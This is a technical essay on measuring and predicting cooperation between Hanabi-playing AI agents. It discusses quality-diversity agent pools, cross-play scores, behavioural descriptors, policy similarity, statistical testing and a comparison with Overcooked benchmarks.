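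Successful agents used these rules heavily. Canaan and colleagues examined 30 of the best agents they had evolved in 2018 to play with copies of themselves, and PlayJustHinted was the first rule in 24 of them. Agents from two different runs could therefore both treat a hinted card as playable without either search having discovered that convention.

The library also allows few arbitrary codes. None of the rules listed in the 2018 paper gives a particular colour its own meaning, such as "red means play your fifth card". The actor-critic agents in *The Hanabi Challenge* learned codes of that kind, which were incompatible with one another. A rule-based agent could not have learned them.

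Agents can still misunderstand each other. One rule gives hints about useless cards so that the partner can discard them. If an agent using this rule names the colour of a useless card and its partner follows a bold version of PlayJustHinted, the partner may play the card and lose a life. The descriptors don't prevent two such agents from occupying the same niche. The high cross-play scores suggest that, in this family of agents, such misunderstandings are rare or have little effect on the score, but they are weak evidence about agents that invent their own conventions.

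Newer methods can produce partners without a rule library. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to the numerical parameters of a whole team's policies and computes the descriptors from the team's behaviour. Team members don't have to be identical, so the search could find players who are good only because they complement each other. The corresponding-agents test would be much more demanding to repeat with these partners, because two runs could fill the same niche with teams that use different codes.

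### One agent in several niches

The published grid also suggests that some of the 326 niches contain the same agent. This is an inference, since neither study reports duplicates, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. Four niches that meet at a single corner all have a score of exactly 17.68:

| Communicativeness | Risk aversion 0.75–0.80 | Risk aversion 0.80–0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70–0.75 | 17.68 | 17.68 |
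| 0.75–0.80 | 17.68 | 17.68 |

Even a single agent would rarely get the same average, to two decimal places, in two separate sets of 1,000 games, because the standard error is about 0.09. The most likely explanation is that the four elites behave identically and played the same deals in the final evaluation. Their average scores with the whole pool also match, at 9.42.

An agent whose true communicativeness is about 0.75 and whose true risk aversion is about 0.80 would produce this pattern. It sits where the four niches meet, so small measurement errors could place it in any of them. About one new candidate in ten is an exact copy of an existing elite, because half of all candidates come from a single parent and the chance that none of a candidate's 15 rules changes is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. Each copy plays its own 100 games, so it gets slightly different descriptor values and may be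 placed in a neighbouring niche. Changes to rules that the agent never uses create more agents that behave identically.

*Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem more generally. Solutions whose measured descriptors vary a lot tend to enter several cells, and in bad cases a few of them fill the whole collection. The Hanabi grid is nowhere near that point, but 26 of the 124 niches that score at least 10 have exactly the same score as a neighbour. Some of these matches may be coincidences, and some may involve closely related agents that aren't identical. For example, another block of four niches all score 19.26, but their averages with the whole pool range from 11.51 to 11.59, so at least one of the four agents seems to behave differently with other partners.

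Duplicates make the average cross-play score less informative, though not wrong. If one agent fills four niches in run 1 and another fills the same four in run 2, the study counts four successful pairings although it has tested only one. The method that Flageat and colleagues proposed in 2025 would reduce the problem. It uses a quarter of its evaluations to measure existing elites again, combines the new results with the old ones, and moves an elite if the combined results place it in a different niche. Copies of one agent would then tend to converge on the same niche, where only the best is kept.

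### Weak niches and averages

Many of the elites are bad players. In the first 2019 run, 141 of the 326 score below 5 points and 50 score below 1. Two agents that each score half a point with a copy of themselves will probably score about half a point together too, so we learn almost nothing about style from their agreement. The niches with bad players count as much in the average as the ones with the best players.

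The averages still rule out a widespread failure among good agents, because the overall average fell by only 0.03 points. The 73 niches that score 15 or more contribute almost half of all the points in the grid, so if their elites had dropped to about 3 points with their counterparts, as the actor-critic agents did with strangers, the overall average would have fallen by more than 3 points.

Smaller or rarer failures could have gone unnoticed. Across about 325 niches, an average gap of 0.03 adds up to roughly 10 points per pair of runs. That total could come from ten of the best niches each losing a point, or from a single pair dropping from 20 points to 10. Gains in other niches could also hide larger losses. The best niches matter most to someone choosing a partner, and an average over the whole grid is a poor guide to any one of them.

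The lenient 2019 scoring may also hide some failures, because two agents that misread each other late in the game would keep the points they had already scored.

The method aimed to cover the whole range, so weak agents are expected. More recent work on generating partners measures the balance between quality and diversity. *PopGen* (2026), which builds a population from behaviours that a language model describes, reports the two separately for sets of 30 behaviours. Compared with SemDiv, an earlier method, it gained 30 per cent in diversity and lost 6 per cent in quality. The Hanabi studies could similarly report results for strong and weak niches separately.

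### Reporting each niche separately

The researchers already had most of the data for a more informative report. For each niche and each pair of runs, they could subtract the average of the two agents' self-play scores from their cross-play score. With 1,000 games for each of the three scores and a typical spread, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.11 points, which is precise enough to detect a loss of half a point in a single niche. Three runs give nearly 1,000 such comparisons, so about 50 would look unusual by chance at the 5 per cent threshold. The researchers would therefore need to run new games for any surprising niche before trying to explain it.

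The same table could show how closely the landscape recurs. Mouret and Clune propose a measure called global reliability, which compares each run with the best result that any run achieved:

Global reliability of run r = (1/N) × [ s(r,1)/b(1) + s(r,2)/b(2) + … + s(r,N)/b(N) ]

N is the number of niches that at least one run filled, s(r,i) is run r's score in niche i (zero if it found nothing), and b(i) is the best score that any run found there. A run that matches the best score in every niche has a value of 1. Missing niches lower the value, whereas an average over filled niches leaves them out. The drawback in Hanabi is that scoring 0.04 where the best score is 0.08 lowers the value as much as scoring 10 where the best is 20. Differences in points would be easier to interpret.

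A useful report would include re-measured descriptors and flag neighbouring niches that contain the same agent. It would also give the number of games that ended on a third lost life, to show misunderstandings that lenient scoring hides.

The most valuable addition would be a set of control pairs. An agent from run 1 could play with its counterpart from run 2 and with agents from other niches of run 2 that have the same self-play score. If it did just as well with the others, the high scores of corresponding agents would reflect equal skill and a shared rule library, and knowing the niche would not improve predictions of how well two agents cooperate. If it did better with its counterpart, the descriptors would have captured an aspect of compatibility that skill alone does not explain.

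## Testing whether descriptors predict the score of a pair

Most of an agent's partners will come from a different niche, so a useful prediction has to cover every combination of niches. In 2019, Canaan and colleagues collected the data to test such a prediction by pairing all 326 agents from their first run with one another for 400 games per pair.

The mean score was 6.64, against 8.20 in self-play, but unequal skill could explain the whole gap. If every pair scored the average of its members' self-play scores, the overall mean would be 8.20. If every pair scored what its weaker member scores in self-play, the mean would be about 4.5, based on the published grid. The observed mean lies between these two figures, and neither rule takes style into account.

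### Distance on the grid

Canaan and colleagues also checked whether agents do better with partners from nearby niches. They used Manhattan distance, the number of steps between two niches when each step moves one interval along one descriptor:

d = |i₁ − i₂| + |j₁ − j₂|

Here i and j are the indices of an agent's communicativeness and risk-aversion intervals. The best agent in self-play has a communicativeness of 0.45–0.50 and a risk aversion of 0.80–0.85. An agent with a communicativeness of 0.10–0.15 and a risk aversion of 0.30–0.35 is 7 intervals away on the first scale and 10 on the second, so the distance between them is 17.

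Pair scores mostly fall as distance grows. However, skill alone could produce much of this decline, because the strong agents are all close together. The 22 agents that score at least 19 in self-play are all within 8 steps of each other, and those that score at least 15 are all within 16, so every pair farther apart than that includes an agent that scores below 15. Only one pair is at the longest distance, 33, and its members score 1.25 and 16.66 in self-play.

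### When a different partner is better

In theory, an agent should score about as well with a partner that behaves similarly as with a copy of itself, whether that score is high or low. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone*, call two teammates ε-similar if swapping one for the other changes the probability of any course of play by at most a fraction ε, whoever their partner is. They prove that the expected score with any given partner then also changes by at most that fraction. If ε is 0.1, an agent that scores 20 with a copy of itself will score between 18 and 22 with an ε-similar partner, and an agent that scores 2 will score between 1.8 and 2.2.

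The condition is too strict to apply directly to Hanabi. Two deterministic agents fail it for every ε below 1 if they choose different actions in even one position they can reach. The condition also concerns whole policies, not descriptor values.

The 2019 grid does show weak agents benefiting from different partners. Every agent that scores below 4 in self-play averages more with the pool than with its copy, and every agent that scores above 9 averages less. The best agent drops from 20.51 to 12.47. Most of the weak agents' gain probably comes from having stronger partners, but some of it looks like a matter of style:

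| Communicativeness | Risk aversion | Score with a copy | Average with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.35 | 0.95–1.00 | 3.96 | 9.08 |
| 0.35–0.40 | 0.60–0.65 | 13.47 | 7.30 |

The agent in the top row does far worse with a copy of itself than the other agent does, yet it is the better partner for agents in the pool. It rarely hints and plays only cards that are almost certain to be playable, so two copies probably give each other too little information. A more talkative partner would supply that information. This is complementarity, where two agents do well together because they differ, as opposed to similarity, where they do well because they are alike.

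Canaan and colleagues also recorded which partner scored highest with each agent. For 181 of the 326 agents, the best partner was one of the 22 strongest agents. For another 95, it was an agent with a communicativeness between 0.30 and 0.40, although no agent in that band scores above 15.89 in self-play. One agent in the band scores only 10.94 in self-play but is the best partner for 19 agents, while the strongest agent in self-play is the best partner for 14. The exact counts are unreliable because luck can decide which of two nearly equal partners scores higher over 400 games, but luck is unlikely to explain why so many agents do best with partners from this band.

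The oddest case is a group of ten agents with a risk aversion below 0.2, nine of them below 0.1. Their best partners have a communicativeness of 0.10–0.20 and a risk aversion of 0.30–0.40. Those partners score about 1.5 in self-play but between 6 and 8 with the pool. Canaan and colleagues suspect that the ten agents play cards they know are unplayable and need hints to identify them, so a partner that withholds hints would keep them from playing the wrong cards. The agents and their partners complement each other, but nobody would choose to deploy the ten agents, since none can score more than about 1.7 with its copy.

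Canaan and colleagues found almost the reverse in 2020, which suggests that two kinds of bad player can need opposite partners. In all three runs, some agents did best with partners that hint at nearly every opportunity. The researchers think these are mainly the reckless agents with a low IPP, which still use the information they get, so constant hints improve their plays.

A distance cannot represent any of this. It has the same value for two strong neighbours as for two hopeless ones, and it treats every difference as equally good or bad. Predicting complementarity requires a function of both agents' coordinates, such as this one, where c is communicativeness and r is risk aversion:

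S = k₀ + k₁(c₁ + c₂) + k₂(r₁ + r₂) + k₃c₁c₂ + k₄r₁r₂ + k₅(c₁r₂ + c₂r₁)

The k values are weights estimated from data. A positive k₅ means cautious agents benefit from talkative partners. A negative k₃ means two talkative agents do worse together than expected from their separate tendencies. A realistic version would add squared terms, because the best agents are moderately communicative.

### Skill can look like compatibility

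A pair's score can be divided into the parts that each agent brings to every pairing and a part that belongs to the pair:

S(i, j) = μ + a(i) + a(j) + f(i, j)

Here μ is the mean score over all pairs, a(i) is agent i's average score over all partners minus μ, and f(i, j) is the remainder, or fit. Descriptors can predict S well without predicting f, because high risk aversion is a sign of a strong agent in the 2019 pool. A predictor that had learned only this would be accurate on average but would recommend the same partner to every agent.

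The published averages are enough to calculate how well an agent fits its own copy. For the best agent, the formula without f gives 2 × 12.47 − 6.64 = 18.30, and the actual score is 2.2 points higher. For the quiet, cautious agent in the table above, the formula gives 11.52, and the actual score is 7.6 points lower. The formula is only a rough guide, because it gives some very weak agents negative scores.

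Jeon and Kim published pair scores for six rule-based programs, which make 15 mixed pairs. The pair score correlates at 0.95 with the average of the two members' self-play scores, and at 0.96 with the weaker member's self-play score alone. Any descriptor related to strength would therefore look like an excellent predictor in this group.

The same data still show a slight effect of fit between partners. A program called Flawed, which takes risks and has no strategy for choosing hints, scores 8.48 with IGGI, 9.90 with Piers and 10.00 with VDB. Those three partners score between 15.9 and 16.8 in self-play, so their skill alone would lead us to expect a difference of less than half a point. But IGGI waits for certainty before it plays a card, while Piers and VDB will play one with a 60 per cent chance of success, and poor hints are presumably a bigger handicap for an agent that needs certainty.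 Risk aversion ought to predict this kind of effect, though one bad partner is very little evidence.

Self-play scores are a good baseline only when partners broadly understand each other. When Jeon and Kim paired the same programs with Rainbow agents, the best average was 7.29, even though the Rainbow agents scored close to 20 in self-play. A useful descriptor would have to predict such failures.

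Biologists have the same problem when they predict which drugs bind to which proteins. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) tested baselines that used only how often each protein had bound to anything and ignored the drug. These performed about as well as sophisticated models. The researchers then built test sets in which each drug and protein had about as many positive as negative cases. The baselines' performance fell almost to chance, and a leading model's fell sharply too. The equivalent test in Hanabi is whether a predictor can tell an agent's good partners from its bad ones after each agent's general performance is subtracted from the pair's score.

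### A worked example

Suppose four invented agents have these scores, with self-play on the diagonal:

| | A | B | C | D | Risk aversion | Communicativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| **B** | 17 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **C** | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **D** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The two pairs with similar risk aversion, A with B and C with D, average 11 points, and the other four pairs average 9. This difference does not by itself show that agents cooperate better when their risk aversion is similar.

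The test begins with a prediction from the self-play scores alone. Suppose earlier data showed that the weaker player matters more, and that the best prediction is three-quarters of the weaker score plus a quarter of the stronger one:

| Pair | Predicted from self-play | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| A and C | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| A and D | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| B and C | 10 | 11 | +1 |
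| B and D | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| C and D | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Skill explained all of the apparent advantage of similar risk aversion, since the difference averages 0 both for the two similar pairs and for the other four. Communicativeness still has an effect. The two pairs whose members hint equally often score 1 point below the prediction, while the other four average half a point above it.

With real data, the tester would estimate the weights of the baseline, then add the distance between the agents, and then try the full set of coordinates, measuring at each stage how many points the average error on new pairs falls by. Action agreement should be tested the same way, as a rival predictor. If the baseline were a simple average of the self-play scores, the tester would mistake a weak partner's effect on the score for poor fit and credit distance with predicting it.

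### New agents, not just new pairs

Choosing the new pairs at random from the score table would make the test far too easy. Each agent in the 2019 pool appears in 325 mixed pairs, so the training data would still contain many examples of each member of a new pair, and the predictor could simply learn which agents are good.

Researchers who predict interactions between proteins use a stricter scheme devised by Park and Marcotte, which *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes. It reports results separately according to whether the training data contain both members of a test pair, one member or neither. If a Hanabi tester sets aside 65 of the 326 agents, the mixed pairs divide like this:

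| Members seen in training | Number of pairs | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,930 | The predictor can fill gaps in a known table |
| One | 16,965 | It can judge a newcomer as a partner for known agents |
| Neither | 2,080 | The descriptors carry over to new agents |

The tester would train on some of the pairs in the top row and test on the rest. The bottom row is the relevant test for someone with two unfamiliar agents.

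It is safer to train the predictor on one complete run of the search and test it on pairs from another than to set aside individual agents, because copies or close relatives of those agents from neighbouring niches may remain in the training data. Canaan and colleagues produced suitable data in their 2020 study, where they played all the pairs within each of three runs. However, the agents in every run draw on the same rule library, so success would not show that the predictor works for agents with other conventions.

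### Shuffling the labels

Reusing agents also makes ordinary significance tests misleading, because the pairs are not independent observations. The 326 agents form 52,975 mixed pairs, and one unusually good agent raises the scores of all 325 pairs it belongs to.

The standard remedy is to shuffle the agents instead of the pairs. The tester keeps the score table fixed, randomly reassigns each agent's descriptors to another agent, and recalculates how well they predict the scores. After thousands of shuffles, the p-value is the proportion of shuffles that predict the scores at least as well as the real arrangement. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes this as shuffling the rows and columns of a table together. This breaks the link between the descriptor table and the score table but preserves the structure within each. When both tables contain distances, the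 procedure is called a Mantel test. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) also describes a partial version that controls for a third table, which here could hold the baseline predictions.

In the invented example, shuffling the communicativeness values can produce only three different sets of matching pairs. Of these, the real arrangement shows the largest advantage for unlike partners, so the p-value is 1/3, and four agents could never give convincing evidence. With eight agents, four at each value, there would be 35 sets, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.03.

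Dekker and Krause (2026), in *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, simulated networks of 20 to 100 members, with counts such as the number of messages between two people, and tested for effects that did not exist. A conventional test should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, but in the worst conditions it did so 96 per cent of the time. When the model also included each member's own tendency to send and receive, permutation tests, which shuffle the data, raised false alarms between 3.5 and 7 per cent of the time in every condition. Including these tendencies also raised the permutation tests' chance of detecting a small real effect from at most 32 per cent to at least 99.9 per cent.

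Shared members cause the same problem in Hanabi, though these exact rates won't carry over because Hanabi averages are not message counts. The approach that Dekker and Krause study also accounts for the skill baseline. The tester first removes whatever the baseline can explain from the descriptor predictor, then shuffles only what is left, so the baseline predictions stay attached to the right pairs. If the data come from several runs, the tester shuffles agents only within each run.

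An agent's own tendency can replace the self-play baseline for explaining a finished score table, but it cannot be used to predict how a new agent will do, because estimating it requires games with many partners.

### How a test goes wrong

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The descriptors only measure skill | Self-play scores predict just as well alone, and the predictor recommends the same partner to nearly everyone |
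| The predictor has memorised agents | Its error is much larger for pairs in which both agents are new |
| Copies of one agent are in both the training and test data | Setting aside single agents hardly changes the error, but setting aside a whole run increases it sharply |
| The significance test treats pairs as independent | It still finds "significant" effects far more than 5 per cent of the time after the tester shuffles the labels |
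| Weak agents account for the accuracy | The correlation is high over the whole grid but close to zero among agents that score at least 15 |
| The predictor allows only for similarity | It underrates the same combinations of niches again and again |
| Each pair has played too few games | After subtracting the baseline, the averages from odd and even games barely agree |

The problem with weak agents is especially likely in Hanabi, where pair scores in the 2019 pool range from almost zero to about 20. A predictor can achieve a high correlation just by separating bad agents from good ones, but people choosing a partner usually have several good agents available.

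### Event counts in Overcooked

Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, is the other common test of cooperation with strangers. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes each Overcooked agent with a list of average event counts per game, such as how often it picks up an onion, puts an ingredient in a pot, leaves something on a counter, delivers a soup or stands still. This list is the agent's descriptor.

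They used these counts to choose varied test partners. They created candidates by training agents with extra rewards or penalties for particular events, such as a large penalty for picking up onions. They trained a best response alongside each candidate, which is an agent that learned to score as highly as possible with that candidate. They then compared two ways of choosing a varied group from 176 candidates in one kitchen layout. Choosing candidates whose own event counts varied produced less varied best responses than choosing candidates whose best responses had varied event counts.

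Partners can therefore behave differently but need similar things from a teammate. A cook who never fetches onions and one who dislikes fetching plates have very different event counts, yet a teammate who fetches everything might suit both. The distance between their descriptors would then exaggerate how much the choice of partner matters. A function of both agents' descriptors could avoid this error if it were trained on enough data to learn which differences don't affect the score.

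Wang and colleagues also account for skill by dividing an agent's score with a partner by the score of that partner's best response. An agent that scores 60 with a partner whose best response scores 80 gets 0.75, so it isn't penalised for having a limited partner. By this measure, the training methods they tested did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. The drawback is that a best response must be trained for every partner.

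The study did not test whether event counts predict the scores of new pairs, although its data would suit such a test. The choice of layout would matter, because Wang and colleagues found that two commonly used layouts barely separated good training methods from poor ones, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) concludes that the original game poses no meaningful challenge for agents meeting strangers. If almost any competent pair does well, there is little difference in compatibility to predict. The newer version includes layouts designed to require coordination, so it would make a better test.

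### Measures that need the pair's own games

Some measures of cooperation correlate with pair scores even more strongly than self-play scores do, but they are not predictions. *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory* (Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth, 2023) calculated one from records of two agents playing together. For every two consecutive actions, it classed each as a hint, a discard or a play, and noted whether the second led to a point, an error or neither.

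They then measured synergy, the information about the result that only the two actions together provide. Suppose two players each choose between two buttons at random, and the team scores whenever they press the same one. One player's choice alone gives no information about the result, but both choices together determine it, so all the information is synergy. In Hanabi, a play's chance of success can depend on whether it follows a hint or a discard, and synergy captures part of that dependence.

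Over 1,000 games in each setting, the share of information that was synergy correlated at 0.90 with the scores of five rule-based agents in self-play. When the strongest of them, Piers, played with the others, the correlation was 0.99. Each correlation is based on only about five points, and high correlations are easy to get from so few.

The games needed to calculate synergy already give the pair's average score, so Wollstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the measure arguably adds little in Hanabi. Synergy can still describe how a pair cooperates, including imbalances that a single pair score could not show. When VDB played with a weaker agent called Internal, synergy was higher for the results of Internal's actions than for the results of VDB's, which the researchers interpret as the stronger agent helping the weaker one more than the reverse.

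The same distinction applies to communicativeness and IPP. If the tester calculates them from the games whose score they are supposed to predict, they partly measure the result, because a partner who gives good hints raises both the IPP and the score. A fair test uses descriptors calculated from games with other partners.

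## Comparing descriptors with policy similarity

Policy similarity is the main alternative to descriptors. Unlike communicativeness, risk aversion and IPP, it can detect that two agents attach different meanings to a hint. The evidence from Hanabi seems mixed. In the studies by Canaan and colleagues, corresponding agents cooperated well although they often chose different actions, which favours descriptors. Jeon and Kim found that pairs of reinforcement learners scored worse the more their choices differed, which favours policy similarity.

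### Measuring how alike two policies are

The simplest measure of policy similarity is action agreement, the share of game states in which two agents choose the same action. Both agents see each state from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

Some agents choose at random, with a different probability for each action. For these agents, the Jensen–Shannon divergence uses more of the available information, because it compares the probabilities themselves:

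JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p(a) log₂[p(a)/m(a)] + ½ Σ q(a) log₂[q(a)/m(a)]

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities with which the two agents choose action a in a given state, m(a) is their average, and each sum covers all legal actions. The divergence is 0 if the agents have identical probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. The tester averages it over all the states.

Suppose one agent plays a card with probability 0.6 and gives a hint with probability 0.4, and another agent has these probabilities swapped. Their most likely actions differ, but the divergence is only 0.03. Now suppose one agent plays the card with probability 0.51 and gives a hint with probability 0.49, while another always plays the card. They have the same most likely action, but the divergence is 0.30.

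Random choices can make an agent disagree with itself. The rule library behind the 2019 and 2020 pools includes rules such as "give a random hint", and an agent that picks at random from eight hints will match its own copy only one time in eight. Some of the disagreement between corresponding agents may come from such rules. A tester can check this by giving each agent every state twice and reporting how often it repeats its choice.

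Genotype distance compares how agents are built, such as their lists of rules. As we have seen, it can make agents that behave similarly look very different. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports the same problem for learned policies, which it describes as logical rules. As two warehouse robots trained together, their rules became more alike in what they recommended, but not significantly more alike in how they were written. Neural networks are even harder to compare this way, because reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights without changing the agent's actions.

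### Which positions to compare

The same two agents can agree at very different rates depending on where the states come from. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues had every agent from run 1 play ten games with a copy of itself, then used the resulting 149,611 states to compare agents from all three runs. (The 2019 paper gives 100 games per agent for about 140,000 states, but that would be only four turns a game, so the number was probably ten there too.) The study therefore compared agents from runs 2 and 3 only in states that agents from run 1 had reached. It also included many states from games between weak agents, which a strong agent might never reach.

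This is a particular problem for learned agents. Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent that trains with copies of itself learns to handle only the positions its own play leads to, and a new partner is likely to lead it into unfamiliar ones.

Suppose agents A and B would make the same choice in 95 per cent of the positions from A's games. In the other 5 per cent, B would give a colour hint, which A never does. A has never received a colour hint either, so it might respond by playing any card. That response would harm the pair's play, but no position from A's games follows a colour hint. Some positions from B's games do, so agreement there might be only 90 per cent. A tester should therefore measure agreement on positions from both agents' games and report the two figures separately. Positions from games that A and B play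 together would be the most relevant, but collecting them means playing the games that the measure is supposed to replace.

Two agents that usually make the same choices can also play different games. If they match in 98 per cent of positions, and their disagreements are scattered at random, the chance that they would make the same choices throughout a 66-turn game is 0.98⁶⁶, or about 26 per cent.

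### What 58 per cent agreement means

Corresponding agents agreed in only 58 per cent of states in 2019 and 62 per cent in 2020, yet they scored well together. This suggests but does not establish that being in the same niche matters more than having the same policy.

However, 58 per cent is high for Hanabi. Agents had an average of 13 legal actions in each state, so two agents choosing at random would match only about 8 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is random matching and 1 is perfect agreement, 58 and 62 per cent become about 0.55 and 0.59. Canaan and colleagues describe 62 per cent as much higher than they would expect from unrelated agents.

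Random choice is also a weak baseline, because any sensible player ignores most legal actions. Other agents from the same pool make a better comparison. Corresponding agents, which come from separate searches, are almost as alike as neighbours within the first 2019 run, which agreed in 66 per cent of states. They are far more alike than that run's most distant agents, which agreed in 7 per cent.

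Part of the link between descriptors and agreement is simple arithmetic. Suppose agent A gives a hint in a share c₁ of the positions where a token is available, and agent B does so in a share c₂. Wherever one hints and the other doesn't, they disagree, so:

agreement ≤ 1 − |c₁ − c₂|

In the 2019 pool, one of the two most distant agents gives hints on fewer than 5 per cent of its opportunities and the other on at least 95 per cent. If each keeps to its rate in the test positions, they can choose the same action in at most 10 per cent of the positions where a hint token is available. Canaan and colleagues acknowledge that distant agents "will necessarily take different actions".

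Corresponding agents have both matching descriptors and fairly similar policies, so either could explain why they cooperate well. Canaan and colleagues published only averages, which can't separate the two explanations, but results for individual pairs might. In each of the 931 corresponding pairs in the 2020 study, the two agents have nearly the same descriptor values, while their agreement presumably varies a good deal around 62 per cent. If the pairs with low agreement lost more points relative to self-play, policy similarity would provide information that the niche doesn't.

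### Eleven Rainbow agents

Jeon and Kim trained 11 Rainbow agents separately and had each of the 55 possible pairs play 1,000 games. They also recorded about 86,000 states from 1,100 games and compared the agents' choices in them, using a measure they call behavioural difference:

BD = Σ |xₙ − yₙ|

For each state n, xₙ is a list with a 1 for the action the first agent chooses and a 0 for every other action, and yₙ is the same list for the second agent. A state adds 0 to BD if the agents choose the same action and 2 if they choose different actions, because the lists then differ in two places. Two agents that differ in three states out of five therefore have a BD of 6. With N states in total, action agreement is 1 − BD/(2N), so any correlation with BD is also a correlation with action agreement, with the sign reversed.

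The correlation between BD and the pair's score was −0.978, so a straight line would account for 96 per cent of the variation in scores. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain this, because all 11 agents score almost 20 with copies of themselves. This is an advantage over the 2019 pool, where skill varies so widely that other effects are hard to see.

But Agent 7 has a large influence on the result. It scored 19.58 in self-play and failed with all the other agents, while most of the other pairs scored above 10. It also made very different choices from the rest. Agent 7 is in 10 of the 55 pairs, so the data probably form two clusters, one with similar policies and good scores and the other with dissimilar policies and poor scores. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity is unrelated to score within either one.

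A rough calculation shows how much of the correlation this could explain. Suppose the clusters are D standard deviations apart on both measures, counting in units of the spread within a cluster, and that neither cluster has any internal relationship. The size of the correlation is then:

r = 0.149 D² / (1 + 0.149 D²)

The 0.149 is the product of the shares of pairs in each cluster, 10/55 × 45/55. Clusters 6 standard deviations apart would give a correlation of 0.84, and reaching 0.978 would take a gap of about 17 standard deviations. Similarity therefore seems likely to predict scores among the other ten agents too, but this depends on how widely their scores vary. The correlation for the 45 pairs without agent 7 would show whether it does, but Jeon and Kim do not report it. They also do not report communicativeness or IPP for any of the Rainbow agents. If agent 7 has ordinary values on both,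 the two descriptors would not have predicted the most important failure in the pool.

For Rainbow agents paired with six rule-based programs, the correlation was only −0.554, which accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation. Jeon and Kim attribute the drop to the narrow range of scores, since no mixed pair averaged more than 7.29. That is plausible, because a correlation usually shrinks when one of the measures hardly varies. Another reason could be that similarity doesn't measure skill, and the rule-based programs' self-play scores range from 7.59 to 16.74. It may also be that once two agents disagree about almost everything, further disagreement makes little difference to an already bad score.

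The published numbers have two problems that matter for reuse. Eleven Rainbow agents and six programs make 66 mixed pairs, but the summary table lists only 33, and the paper doesn't explain why. The text also gives the differences between Rainbow agents and programs as above 45,000, for a set of 52,000 states. If this is the number of states where they differ, they agree at most 13 per cent of the time. If it is the BD, which counts every difference twice, they could agree as much as 57 per cent of the time.

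Jeon and Kim also sort pairs into categories. A pair is a "failure" if it scores less than both members do in self-play, a "success" if it scores between their self-play scores, and a "synergy" if it beats both. All 55 Rainbow pairs are failures, including those that cooperated reasonably well. The size of the loss in points is more informative, because two agents that each score 20.0 with a copy of themselves and 19.9 together would also count as a failure.

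### Two pairs that neither predictor can tell apart

Suppose a player holds one playable card, which is either the oldest or the newest in their hand. Their partner can always name red or blue without pointing at either of those two cards. When agent M says red, it means "play your oldest card", and when it says blue, it means "play your newest". Agent N uses the opposite code. The table shows the points that each hint earns:

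| Agent giving the hint | Partner is M | Partner is N |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 1 | 0 |
| **N** | 0 | 1 |

Each zero also loses the team a life. M and N hint equally often and have equally little information about the cards they play, so all their descriptors match and the distance between them on any grid is zero. A predictor based on that distance would predict that they do as well together as with copies of themselves, but when they are paired, every hint leads to a mistake.

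More descriptors of the same type would not help. The Hanabi deck has the same cards in every colour, so a tester could swap the colours throughout an agent's policy without changing how often it hints, how much it knows about the cards it plays or how well it scores in self-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a line of work on this problem, in which players can agree on a learning algorithm beforehand but not on labels for their actions and observations.

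Now suppose that agents P and Q use the same code for hints but differ in how they discard. When each of them knows that several of its cards are useless, P discards the oldest one and Q discards the newest. These are the points they earn in a stretch of play where a copy would earn one:

| | Partner is P | Partner is Q |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 1 |
| **Q** | 1 | 1 |

P and Q lose nothing by playing together, but if such discards make up half of the test positions, their action agreement is only 50 per cent. The clashing colour codes could also affect half of the positions for M and N, so their agreement would be 50 per cent too. The two pairs would then have the same descriptors and the same agreement, although P and Q always succeed and M and N always fail. Even a predictor that combined both measures would have to forecast the same result for both pairs.

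High agreement can also be misleading. If the colour code matters in only 10 per cent of positions, M and N agree in the other 90 per cent, but a 66-turn game still contains six or seven positions where they disagree. About half of these involve playing a card, which is enough to lose all three lives.

Lupu and colleagues study a simple game that contains both situations. One player picks one of ten rows, the other picks one of ten columns, and both receive the payoff where the row and column meet. The first two rows both give 1 with the first column, so choosing between them makes no difference. Each of the other eight rows gives 1 with its own column and at most 0.02 with any other. Agents trained alone learned to score 1 with themselves but did only slightly better than chance with each other.

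A more detailed record of behaviour could distinguish the Hanabi pairs. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) tabulates how likely an agent is to take each action after each possible action by its partner. Tables from self-play would show that M plays its oldest card after a red hint and N plays its newest. Comparing only the plays that follow hints would reveal the clash between M and N without counting the harmless difference between P and Q. Like communicativeness, such a table can be computed from ordinary game records, but it needs many more games because it has up to 20 rows and 20 columns.

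### Defining diversity by whether agents cooperate

Researchers who train varied partners have faced the same weakness in policy similarity. Agents rewarded during training for acting differently can earn the reward with differences that don't matter. Cui and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that wiggles a finger at some point instead of learning a new way to walk.

Lupu and colleagues address this with trajectory diversity, which compares stretches of play instead of single actions. It is a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence with an adjustable setting, γ, between 0 and 1. When examining turn t, it weights an action at turn t′ by γ^|t − t′|. With γ = 0, only the action at turn t counts. With γ = 1, all actions in the game count equally, so a single odd action can make two otherwise identical games look completely different. Lower values limit the effect of such an action to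 nearby turns.

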